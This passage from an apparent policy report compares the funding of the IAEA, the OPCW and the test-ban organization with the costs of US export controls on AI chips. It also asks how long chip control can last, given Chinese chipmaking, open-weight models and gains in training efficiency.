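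Records from other UN bodies suggest that the two governments have behaved differently. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes a UN spokesman as saying that China had paid its regular UN dues for 2026, more than $641 million, by the start of September (*联合国秘书长办公室：中国已缴纳联合国常规预算会费*, 2026). By the end of August, China had also paid most of its dues to the UN's food agency, while the United States had paid nothing for the year and still owed $90 million and €58 million from earlier years. The next four largest payers owed the agency nothing from earlier years, although Britain had not yet paid for 2026 either.

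#### What the voting rule allows

The two-year limit does little to prevent late payment, because the IAEA charges no interest and a government loses nothing until it reaches the limit. The United States could owe the agency almost €220 million indefinitely and keep its vote, as long as it paid about a full year's dues every year from then on. It would gain from the delay only once, but the agency would have to operate without that money for as long as the debt lasted.

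The same rule may soon affect the United States at the UN. The blogger casquebleu, in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, estimated that American arrears could exceed $5.3 billion in 2026 and that Washington might have to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, a congressional document shows that the government intends to pay less. If both figures are right, Washington is willing to risk its vote in the General Assembly. At the IAEA, Carlson and Tilemann think that the threat of losing a vote has so far prevented long defaults.

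The IAEA has proposed raising its Working Capital Fund, the cash reserve that covers gaps between payments, to one twelfth of its regular budget, and the EU supports this. The fund would then hold about €37 million, enough for a month. Unpaid dues at the end of 2025 were more than three times that amount.

### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The OPCW checks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy their stockpiles and do not make new weapons. It charges members dues on the UN's scale, so the United States pays 22 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* lists two other sources of money: unspent funds from earlier years, and the payments that countries with chemical weapons must make to reimburse the agency for verifying their destruction. The United States paid for inspections of its own stockpile until it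 destroyed its last chemical weapons in 2023.

Charging the owners of the weapons is a fair way to divide the cost, and it doesn't depend on a dominant power's generosity. But the income ends once the stockpiles are destroyed. The agency still has to inspect chemical plants and investigate suspected attacks, and it must then rely almost entirely on dues.

In November 2025 the OPCW (2025) called on its members to pay their 2026 dues in full and on time. The United States, in its *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), supported a budget with zero nominal growth that would advance the agency's core mission. A year later, the agency was short a quarter of its €83 million budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that missing American payments were the main cause. The OPCW's new director general,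 Sabrina Dallafior, told her staff that the largest payer had not paid its full dues and that operations would pause in December. The agency may also have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria.

The missing quarter is about €21 million, and annual American dues are about €18 million. In April 2017, after a nerve gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 Tomahawk missiles, each costing more than $1 million, at a Syrian air base. That strike cost far more than the United States owed the inspectors in 2026, when they could finally work in Syria with the Syrian government's help.

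### The test-ban organization

The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The organization that would enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already exists in provisional form. Its more than 300 stations around the world monitor shock waves and low-frequency sound and sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. In 2015 its budget was €100.5 million, against €69.3 million for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, though it had only about half the staff, according to Findlay. Much of its money goes into equipment.

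For most of the test-ban organization's history, the United States has paid more than a fifth of the budget, although the Senate rejected the treaty. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped paying for work on future on-site inspections but kept funding the monitoring stations. The Obama administration later resumed full funding.

The American payments fit the view that a leader pays for its own advantage. The stations gather data from places American sensors cannot easily reach, including Russia and China, and the United States gets the data while remaining free to end its own testing moratorium. The stations also help every other government that wants warning of a test, so the payments could serve a common benefit. The 2001 decision to drop only the inspections is harder to explain by a common benefit, since foreign inspectors could one day have asked to visit American test sites.

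### Why leaders withhold small sums

The view that a large enough state will pay alone is weakest at explaining the arrears. The Iraq war cost the United States more than 1,500 times the IAEA's entire regular budget for 2026, and the American government says that the inspectorates serve its security. By Olson's condition, it should pay its dues promptly and might even pay everyone else's. Olson and Zeckhauser found that larger economies were better at paying their UN dues in 1961, but in 2026 the IAEA's main problem with unpaid dues was the two largest economies.

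The view that a leader pays for its own advantage explains the frozen budgets, the voluntary contributions and the test-ban payments. It explains the arrears only if the leader gains something by withholding money. Schaefer could point to cuts at the UN that followed American nonpayment, but at the OPCW the United States did not pay its full share of a budget it had already supported freezing.

When a few powers must pay together, they will cheat if punishment is slow, like the rival in the earlier example that gains by not paying until it is caught. At the IAEA everyone can see who hasn't paid, but the penalty takes two years, which may be why the two largest payers, the United States and China, are willing to pay late. There is less evidence that they are reacting to each other, since China paid the UN in full while the United States owed billions.

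Domestic politics is the explanation that best fits the American arrears. When a payment for inspectors is late, no company loses a sale and voters don't notice, so a budget office can postpone the money more easily than it could cancel an order for missiles. Inspectors should still be easy to fund, because small costs spread across all taxpayers provoke little opposition. American payments were late under Biden in 2023 and under Trump in 2026, and the current administration's wish to shed burdens abroad has probably worsened a much older habit of paying late. China's lateness is harder to explain, because outsiders know little about how its government decides when to pay.

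#### Findlay's proposals

If the problem is that governments can postpone dues every year without consequences for themselves, a good reform would give them fewer chances to do so. Findlay wanted a grand bargain that would end shielding and move technical cooperation, nuclear security and the other voluntary programs into the regular budget. Poorer members would get guaranteed aid, and richer ones would get guaranteed money for security. A decade later, the agency still depends on donors for much of its work. The bargain would also make late payment more damaging. If the regular budget covered the agency's full €758.9 million plan for 2026, the United States would owe about €190 million instead of €110 million, so a delay could leave the agency short by about €80 million more.

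He also proposed an endowment, which would protect the agency better because governments would pay only once. At a return of 4 percent a year, an endowment would need about €4.3 billion to cover verification alone. That is nearly ten times the agency's annual regular budget, which governments are reluctant to fund.

A smaller idea was to build an emergency fund from the money the agency has left at the end of each year, which it now returns to its members. This would raise very little, because the agency spent 99.8 percent of its regular budget in 2025 and had less than €1 million left.

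Findlay also looked at charging users, and recommended that most countries pay for technical cooperation. Safeguards could be funded the same way. A charge of about 6.5 euro cents per megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity would raise the €172.4 million that safeguards cost in 2026, at negligible cost to electricity companies. But France would pay about €24 million instead of roughly €6 million, while Germany would pay nothing. An AI inspectorate could similarly charge data center owners.

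Even uncontroversial reforms have moved slowly at the IAEA. In 1999 its members agreed to amend the statute so that the agency could formally adopt a budget every two years, as the rest of the UN did. By 2015 only 57 of the 108 governments needed had ratified the amendment, though Findlay found no real opposition to it and attributed the delay to inertia.

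## What controls on AI chips cost today, and who bears it

The U.S. Commerce Department writes the rules on AI chips, licenses exports and investigates smugglers. Congress pays for this out of the federal budget, and the United States pays no dues because no international agency polices the chips. Companies bear the much larger cost, because they lose the sales that the rules forbid.

### Four years of changing rules

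The controls date from October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licenses for selling China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. BIS almost always refused the licenses, which shut Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, out of China. The same rule covered American chipmaking equipment.

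Nvidia kept selling to China by designing versions of its chips with slower connections between chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion, which stopped those sales, and extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries from which chips might reach China. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H100's computing power but plenty of fast memory. Japan and the Netherlands also limited exports of their own chipmaking machines in 2023, after American pressure.

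In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which let 18 close allies buy chips freely, kept China out, and capped how much compute nearly everyone else could import. That May, before the caps took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. Chip companies and allied governments had protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

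The Trump administration has changed its policy on AI chip sales to China several times. It barred sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and got Nvidia and AMD to agree to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from the AI chips they sold there. By the end of the year it had also agreed to let vetted Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

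### The rules in force in December 2026

The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and covers rented chips. Chinese companies had been using data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore to run chips they could not import. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of compute.

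BIS measures that amount in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that work as a linked group count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large Chinese customer among several small buildings.

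A building with 760 H100s is far too small for satellites to detect reliably, so enforcing the rule depends on what exporters and data center owners know about their customers, and on whether they admit it.

The rule also requires licenses for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS suspects that chips are reaching China through those countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, but it still claims control over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

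### What the government spends

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. This pays for roughly 600 people, who control exports of many goods, including machine tools and software, so only part of the money goes to controls on AI chips. The bureau's entire budget is about half the IAEA's regular budget.

BIS is small relative to the smuggling it has to police. In 2024 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In December 2025 prosecutors announced that they had broken up a smuggling network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with helping to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion, more than ten times BIS's annual budget.

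Some enforcement cases bring in money. In 2025, the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. But such fines go to the Treasury, so catching more offenders does not give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more to spend.

The industry now acknowledges that smuggling is common. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about one H100 per kilowatt, this would be at least 1.5 million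 H100s, near the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025. SemiAnalysis's estimate includes most of another year of shipments, so the two estimates may be close.

House Democrats have started to ask whether the government looked hard enough at chip diversion, and they want records of how officials handled an investigation into it in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

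### What the chip companies lost

The April 2025 ban on the H20 shows most clearly what a control can cost a company. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts bought for the Chinese market that it could not use elsewhere. It also reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next. AMD expected a charge of about $800 million and $1.5 billion in lost revenue over the year.

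Huang's estimate is now far larger. He told House lawmakers on December 1, 2026, that the Chinese market Nvidia had "left behind" was worth about $100 billion a year, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Huang wants access to that market, so he has reason to estimate high, but a rough check gives a figure of the same order of magnitude. China provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. At the company's current pace of sales, the same share would be $60 billion to $70 billion a year.

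In a 2024 paper, Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three other economists studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls of all kinds. They found that the suppliers lost a total of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers' profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell, and the economists found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

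### Whether a lost sale is a real cost

A company barred from selling to one customer loses the difference between that sale and its next best option. Suppose Nvidia could sell a chip in China for $25,000 and the chip costs $6,250 to make, in line with the company's gross margin of about 75 percent. If Nvidia can get more chips than it can sell, it loses $18,750 in profit by giving up the sale. But if it sells every chip it can get, and another customer will pay $24,000 for this one, it loses only $1,000.

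Nvidia currently sells nearly every chip it can get. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Only $2.4 billion of that came from licensed chip sales to China, and the company has since stopped those sales (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Even so, it forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data center compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Other buyers are evidently taking most of the chips that China might have bought.

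The controls benefit other buyers of Nvidia's chips. If Chinese companies could bid for the same chips, prices would rise or customers elsewhere would wait longer. Nvidia's data center customers spend about $430 billion a year at the current pace, so if Chinese bidding raised prices by 2 percent, they would pay nearly $9 billion more. Most of these customers are American, so part of Nvidia's loss is a transfer to other American companies, and the country as a whole loses much less than Nvidia does.

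The companies' best reply is that an open Chinese market would eventually have meant more chips for everyone, because shortages end and chipmakers build new factories according to how many customers they expect. In addition, Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which spends the money on better chips, and they write software for Huawei's hardware. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that further restrictions would harm the American chip industry.

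But Beijing is now keeping Nvidia out of China too. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter after the 15 percent deal. Beijing resisted the H200 too. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July 2026 that very few had shipped. China let the first ones in that August, for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that the two companies must keep most of the chips Washington allowed them outside mainland China. By then, Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the market.

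If Washington dropped its controls tomorrow, Nvidia would probably recover only part of Huang's $100 billion. China has subsidized its chip industry since well before 2022 and would have wanted its own suppliers even without the controls. But the controls made it much easier for Beijing to persuade Chinese companies to buy from those suppliers. For now the shortage keeps the loss to the United States small, but the loss will grow if supply catches up with demand or if Huawei starts to win customers outside China.

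### What allied companies lose

In 2022, the American toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research each warned that the new rules could cost them $2 billion or more in the following year. Instead, Chinese factories bought large numbers of the older machines that the rules still allowed, partly because they feared tighter restrictions. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024. At Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, it was about 40 percent in the year to March 2025.

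That rush is ending, and ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Twenty percent of its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion would be about €6.5 billion, and new American restrictions could take away part of that. The sales ASML has already lost are harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many EUV machines Chinese chipmakers would have bought. The Dutch government licensed the sale of one to a Chinese customer in 2018, but the license lapsed in 2019. The government did not renew it, under American pressure, and ASML never delivered the machine.

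ASML, like Nvidia, can probably sell much of its output elsewhere during a boom. But the Netherlands and Japan benefit less from the controls than the United States does. They share any safety gained by slowing Chinese military AI, but neither has a lead in AI models or AI chips to protect.

### What buyers pay

The rule on rented chips took effect less than three weeks ago, and SemiAnalysis already counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled because of it. Chinese AI developers bear part of this cost because they must find other chips, and the cloud and server companies that built data centers for them bear the rest.

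The exemption for buyers with American headquarters gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data center in Malaysia now needs a license for its chips, while an American competitor can build one there without a license. Nvidia has also announced that its smaller cloud customers outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits, so foreign companies bear some of the cost of enforcing American rules.

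### Selling permission

President Trump negotiated the government's share of the H200 sales himself. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that Trump asked for 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump settled on 25. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had warned that the company had no legal basis for paying part of its profits to the government, according to a congressman's account in The Intellectualist's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (2026). The administration then turned to a 25 percent tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the H200 is made in Taiwan, so the government can tax the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China.

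If the government takes a share of chip revenue, that changes what it loses by keeping a control in place. Suppose Nvidia sells $100 of chips to China at its usual 75 percent margin and pays the 21 percent corporate tax on the profit left after the government's share.

| Government's share of revenue | Treasury receives | Nvidia keeps after tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16 | $59 |
| 15% | $28 | $47 |
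| 25% | $36 | $40 |
| 50% | $55 | $20 |

The total gain to the country is $75 in every row, so the share should make no difference to a government that values a dollar of Nvidia's profit as much as a dollar of its own. But officials who care more about the Treasury would see the sale as more than twice as valuable with a 25 percent share as with none. If the sale did $25 worth of damage to American security, those officials would refuse it without the share and approve it with one. Other countries get none of the money, although they too are less safe if the chips do harm.

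The share also gives Nvidia less reason to lobby for the sale, since the company keeps $40 instead of $59. A fee that took nearly all of the profit would work almost like a ban.

So far the sums have been too small to distort anyone's judgment. A 25% fee on $2.4 billion comes to $600 million, which is more than twice BIS's yearly budget but only about 0.01% of the roughly $5 trillion the government collects each year. BIS also tightened the rules on rented chips while the fee was still available.

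Files that a House committee released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100. If Beijing had let its companies import all of these chips, one year of legal sales would have nearly matched the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China over several years, through 2025.

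The fee also makes it harder for Washington to ask other countries for sacrifices. Washington wants the Dutch to give up sales for security while it allows its own companies' sales for a fee. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the first deal, saying "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips." Trump has since talked about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, which would give it a share of the profit on every Nvidia sale and another reason to want large sales.

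### The fight in Congress

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. Three bills on chips have been attached since July to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
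- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way of checking where exported AI chips are, such as location tracking or inventories.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including ASML's and Tokyo Electron's. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Nvidia had beaten a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, in 2025 with the White House's help. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored both that bill and the AI OVERWATCH Act, says the company spent $5 million lobbying against him. That is very little compared with the $100 billion a year at which Huang values the market. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026) reports that in September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were again asking the administration to remove or soften the new provisions.

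They had less success this time. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (compared in Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 3, just before the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang, its chair, Tim Scott, signed off on the three chip measures. He was the last lawmaker whose sign-off they needed. At the hearing, Scott promised that profit would "never come before patriotism," and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for money (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). As of December 5, Congress had not voted on the final text.

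Negotiators have already reduced what the proposed laws would cost companies. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, and the current one would only require it to ask for American permission. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the tracking requirement and let it choose among several methods, including on-site audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which would give smugglers time to move chips before auditors arrived. IAEA inspectors can arrive at short notice to prevent this.

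Tracking would probably cost the industry less than its lobbying suggests. While the industry was opposing the bill, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirement was technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

China has strong reasons to resist the three measures. When they were added to the defense bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026).

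### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The United States has also used export controls on an American AI developer. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced Claude models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order had called for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their best models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

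Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best products and perhaps some customers permanently. Its users had to switch to weaker models or to a competitor. The federal budget includes none of these losses.

The order comes closest so far to the self-restraint an AI treaty would require, because it held back a leading American company and got nothing from China in return. But it was brief, and Washington kept the power to end it, which it would give up under a treaty. The order is also consistent with a government protecting its lead, since export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners. The November rule deleted the export classification for AI model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created, so it is unclear how the department would control a model next time.

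### Who ends up paying

| Part of the bill | Size | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Running BIS | About $235 million a year, for all export controls | American taxpayers |
| Nvidia's forgone sales in China | $60 billion to $100 billion a year before resale; far less after it | Nvidia, with part of the loss going to other chip buyers as lower prices |
| Charges for unsold H20s and AMD's equivalent | About $5.3 billion in 2025 | Nvidia and AMD |
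| Equipment sales at risk | About €6.5 billion a year at ASML | ASML; Tokyo Electron faces similar losses |
| Canceled or delayed cloud business | $12.58 billion since November 19 | Mostly Asian cloud companies and their Chinese customers |
| Withdrawn models | 19 days of sales | Anthropic and its users |

Nearly all of the cost of the controls falls outside the public budget. Even if only 1 percent of Huang's $100 billion were a true loss to the country, that loss would be more than four times what BIS costs.

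This pattern best fits the view that the leader pays for its own advantage and passes on what costs it can. Allied toolmakers and foreign cloud companies carry much of the cost, while American cloud companies get an exemption. China, the target of the controls, has no reason to share their cost. Officials talk mainly about winning. The Senate hearing was called "Protecting America's AI Advantage," and Scott opened it by warning that the race to control AI would have a winner. Very little in the record suggests that Washington is paying for global safety, as Kindleberger's leader would, though other countries may benefit.

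Domestic politics explains the timing of changes in US chip controls. Between April 2025 and December 2026, the government banned sales of the H20 to China, allowed them, sold permission to export a much stronger chip, and then moved toward banning the next one, while America's lead over China changed far less. Both parties in Congress are still moving to cut off Nvidia's sales there, even though Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world and has direct access to the president. This does not quite fit the usual account, in which companies that lose from a policy organize to block it. The smuggling scandal probably helped Congress's effort, because it gave voters a visible wrongdoer, which ordinary export controls rarely do.

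Costs outside the government's budget are also easier to keep imposing than the IAEA's dues, which a budget office can postpone. Congress doesn't have to appropriate money for a lost sale, so companies keep bearing that cost until a president or Congress changes the rule. The weakness is that a president can change the rule in one conversation with a chief executive.

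## How long control of chips can last

A president can end a chip control quickly, but a control can also stop working while still in force if other countries learn to make the chips or AI developers learn to get by with fewer of them. A government deciding whether to pay for a nonproliferation regime therefore needs some idea of how long it will work.

Suppose that setting up the regime costs the leader K, and that it then brings a benefit of b a year, after running costs, for the T years that control lasts. The leader should pay only if

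bT > K.

If K is 60 and b is 20, control must last more than three years for the leader to come out ahead. If it lasts two years, the leader gets back 40, a net loss of 20. If it lasts six, the leader gets back 120, a net gain of 60.

Building the regime takes up some of those years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed need years of research before governments can use them. If building the regime takes two years, control in the example has to last more than five years instead of three. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras right away, but only where governments let them into the buildings.

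How long control lasts also depends on what the leader wants it for. A leader that wants to stay ahead of a rival benefits every year that it keeps a six-month lead. But if it wants to keep one particular capability, such as designing a dangerous virus, away from everybody else, a six-month lead means that T is half a year. The same chip controls can therefore look like a good long-term investment to a government that wants an advantage and a poor one to a government that fears terrorists.

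### What China can make

Huawei announced in September 2025 that its 2026 chips, the Ascend 950 series, would perform about one quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, does about twice that. Huawei expected to match the H100 in late 2027 and to reach twice that speed in late 2028, which would still leave it a little behind the Blackwell chips that Nvidia began shipping in 2024.

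Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI puts their total computing power in 2026 at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in late 2025 that the share would fall to about 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. Even if Huawei's output instead doubled relative to Nvidia's every year, it would need more than four years to catch up.

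China's main obstacle to making its own advanced chips is equipment. ASML cannot sell its EUV machines to China, so Chinese factories print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for that was 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML needed nearly two decades to get from a prototype to machines that factories could use for commercial chips. China can probably go faster because it knows the method works, but large-scale production before the early 2030s would be a surprise.

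High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, and Huawei has since announced memory of its own.

China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, and SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that it had more computing power than Nvidia's best 72-chip system of the time but used about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, but it is limited by how many chips its factories can make, and that limit should hold for the next few years.

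### What anyone can download

Chip controls do much less to limit the spread of models that already exist. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough chips can then download and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures may understate the lag, because companies often have stronger unreleased models.

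Other measurements differ by a few months. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

In cybersecurity, where the danger is easiest to demonstrate, Epoch AI estimated the lag in October 2026 at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.3 took security fixes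 that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies that governments can no longer keep such abilities from people who would misuse them. That may be right about cyberattacks, but a six-month delay is still useful because software companies can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equivalent. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related argument for concentrating on the leading developers, because governments can see from their models what many more people will soon have. A short T can still justify the cost if b is large enough and the defenders are quick.

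The lag also depends partly on policy. Washington could forbid Amazon to publish weights, and Beijing could do the same to Moonshot AI. Either order would be easy to enforce against a large, known company. But an agreement between the two governments would have to cover both companies, since one publisher is enough to supply everybody.

### The same model from fewer chips

Better training methods weaken chip controls even when nobody publishes a model, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put results from 38 tests on a single scale and estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, somewhat above earlier estimates. Ball put the gain at around 400 percent a year. An older CNAS projection, which also counts cheaper hardware, had the cost of reaching a given level falling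 a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year.

With a sixfold gain each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. To convert operations into chips, suppose that a training run lasts 90 days and uses 40 percent of an H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers. Each chip then performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ takes about 32,500 chips.

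| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 32,500 | 10,800 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Fourfold | 32,500 | 8,100 | 2,000 | 510 |
| Sixfold | 32,500 | 5,400 | 900 | 150 |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100s. At the sixfold rate, the run in the table would need fewer chips than that in about eight months. In two years, the run would need only slightly more than 760 chips, the number at which the new American rule on rented chips applies. Newer chips do more work each, so the sites could be smaller still.

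Training a frontier model may already take less compute than most people assumed. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added that public estimates of these models' compute had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability.

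The news worried people who want treaties based on counting chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI that would make improvements in algorithms public because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models take less compute than expected, many unmonitored clusters may already be large enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He guessed that Anthropic's strongest model line had needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods had since cut this to about 10²⁶. If he is right, the most dangerous models still need a large site, but how long that lasts depends on the same rate of progress.

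China has had enough chips to train a model with 10²⁶ operations for some time. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese owners have 1.1 million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips, which is enough for more than thirty such training runs at once. American controls can keep China from having as many chips as the United States, but they cannot stop it from training a model of this size.

#### What to count

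Training compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers pretrain a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now get much of their progress from later stages and from training on other models' output, which legal thresholds often don't count.

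Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's data on Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models did almost equally well at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, so an inspector who looked only at pretraining would have found them nearly identical.

A regime could test finished models instead of counting operations. Kaplan favors combining tests of ability with checks on whether models can evade monitoring and how much of the research AI is doing itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to internal systems. That could work well for companies that cooperate, but a secret project would not admit evaluators, so someone would still have to find its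 chips.

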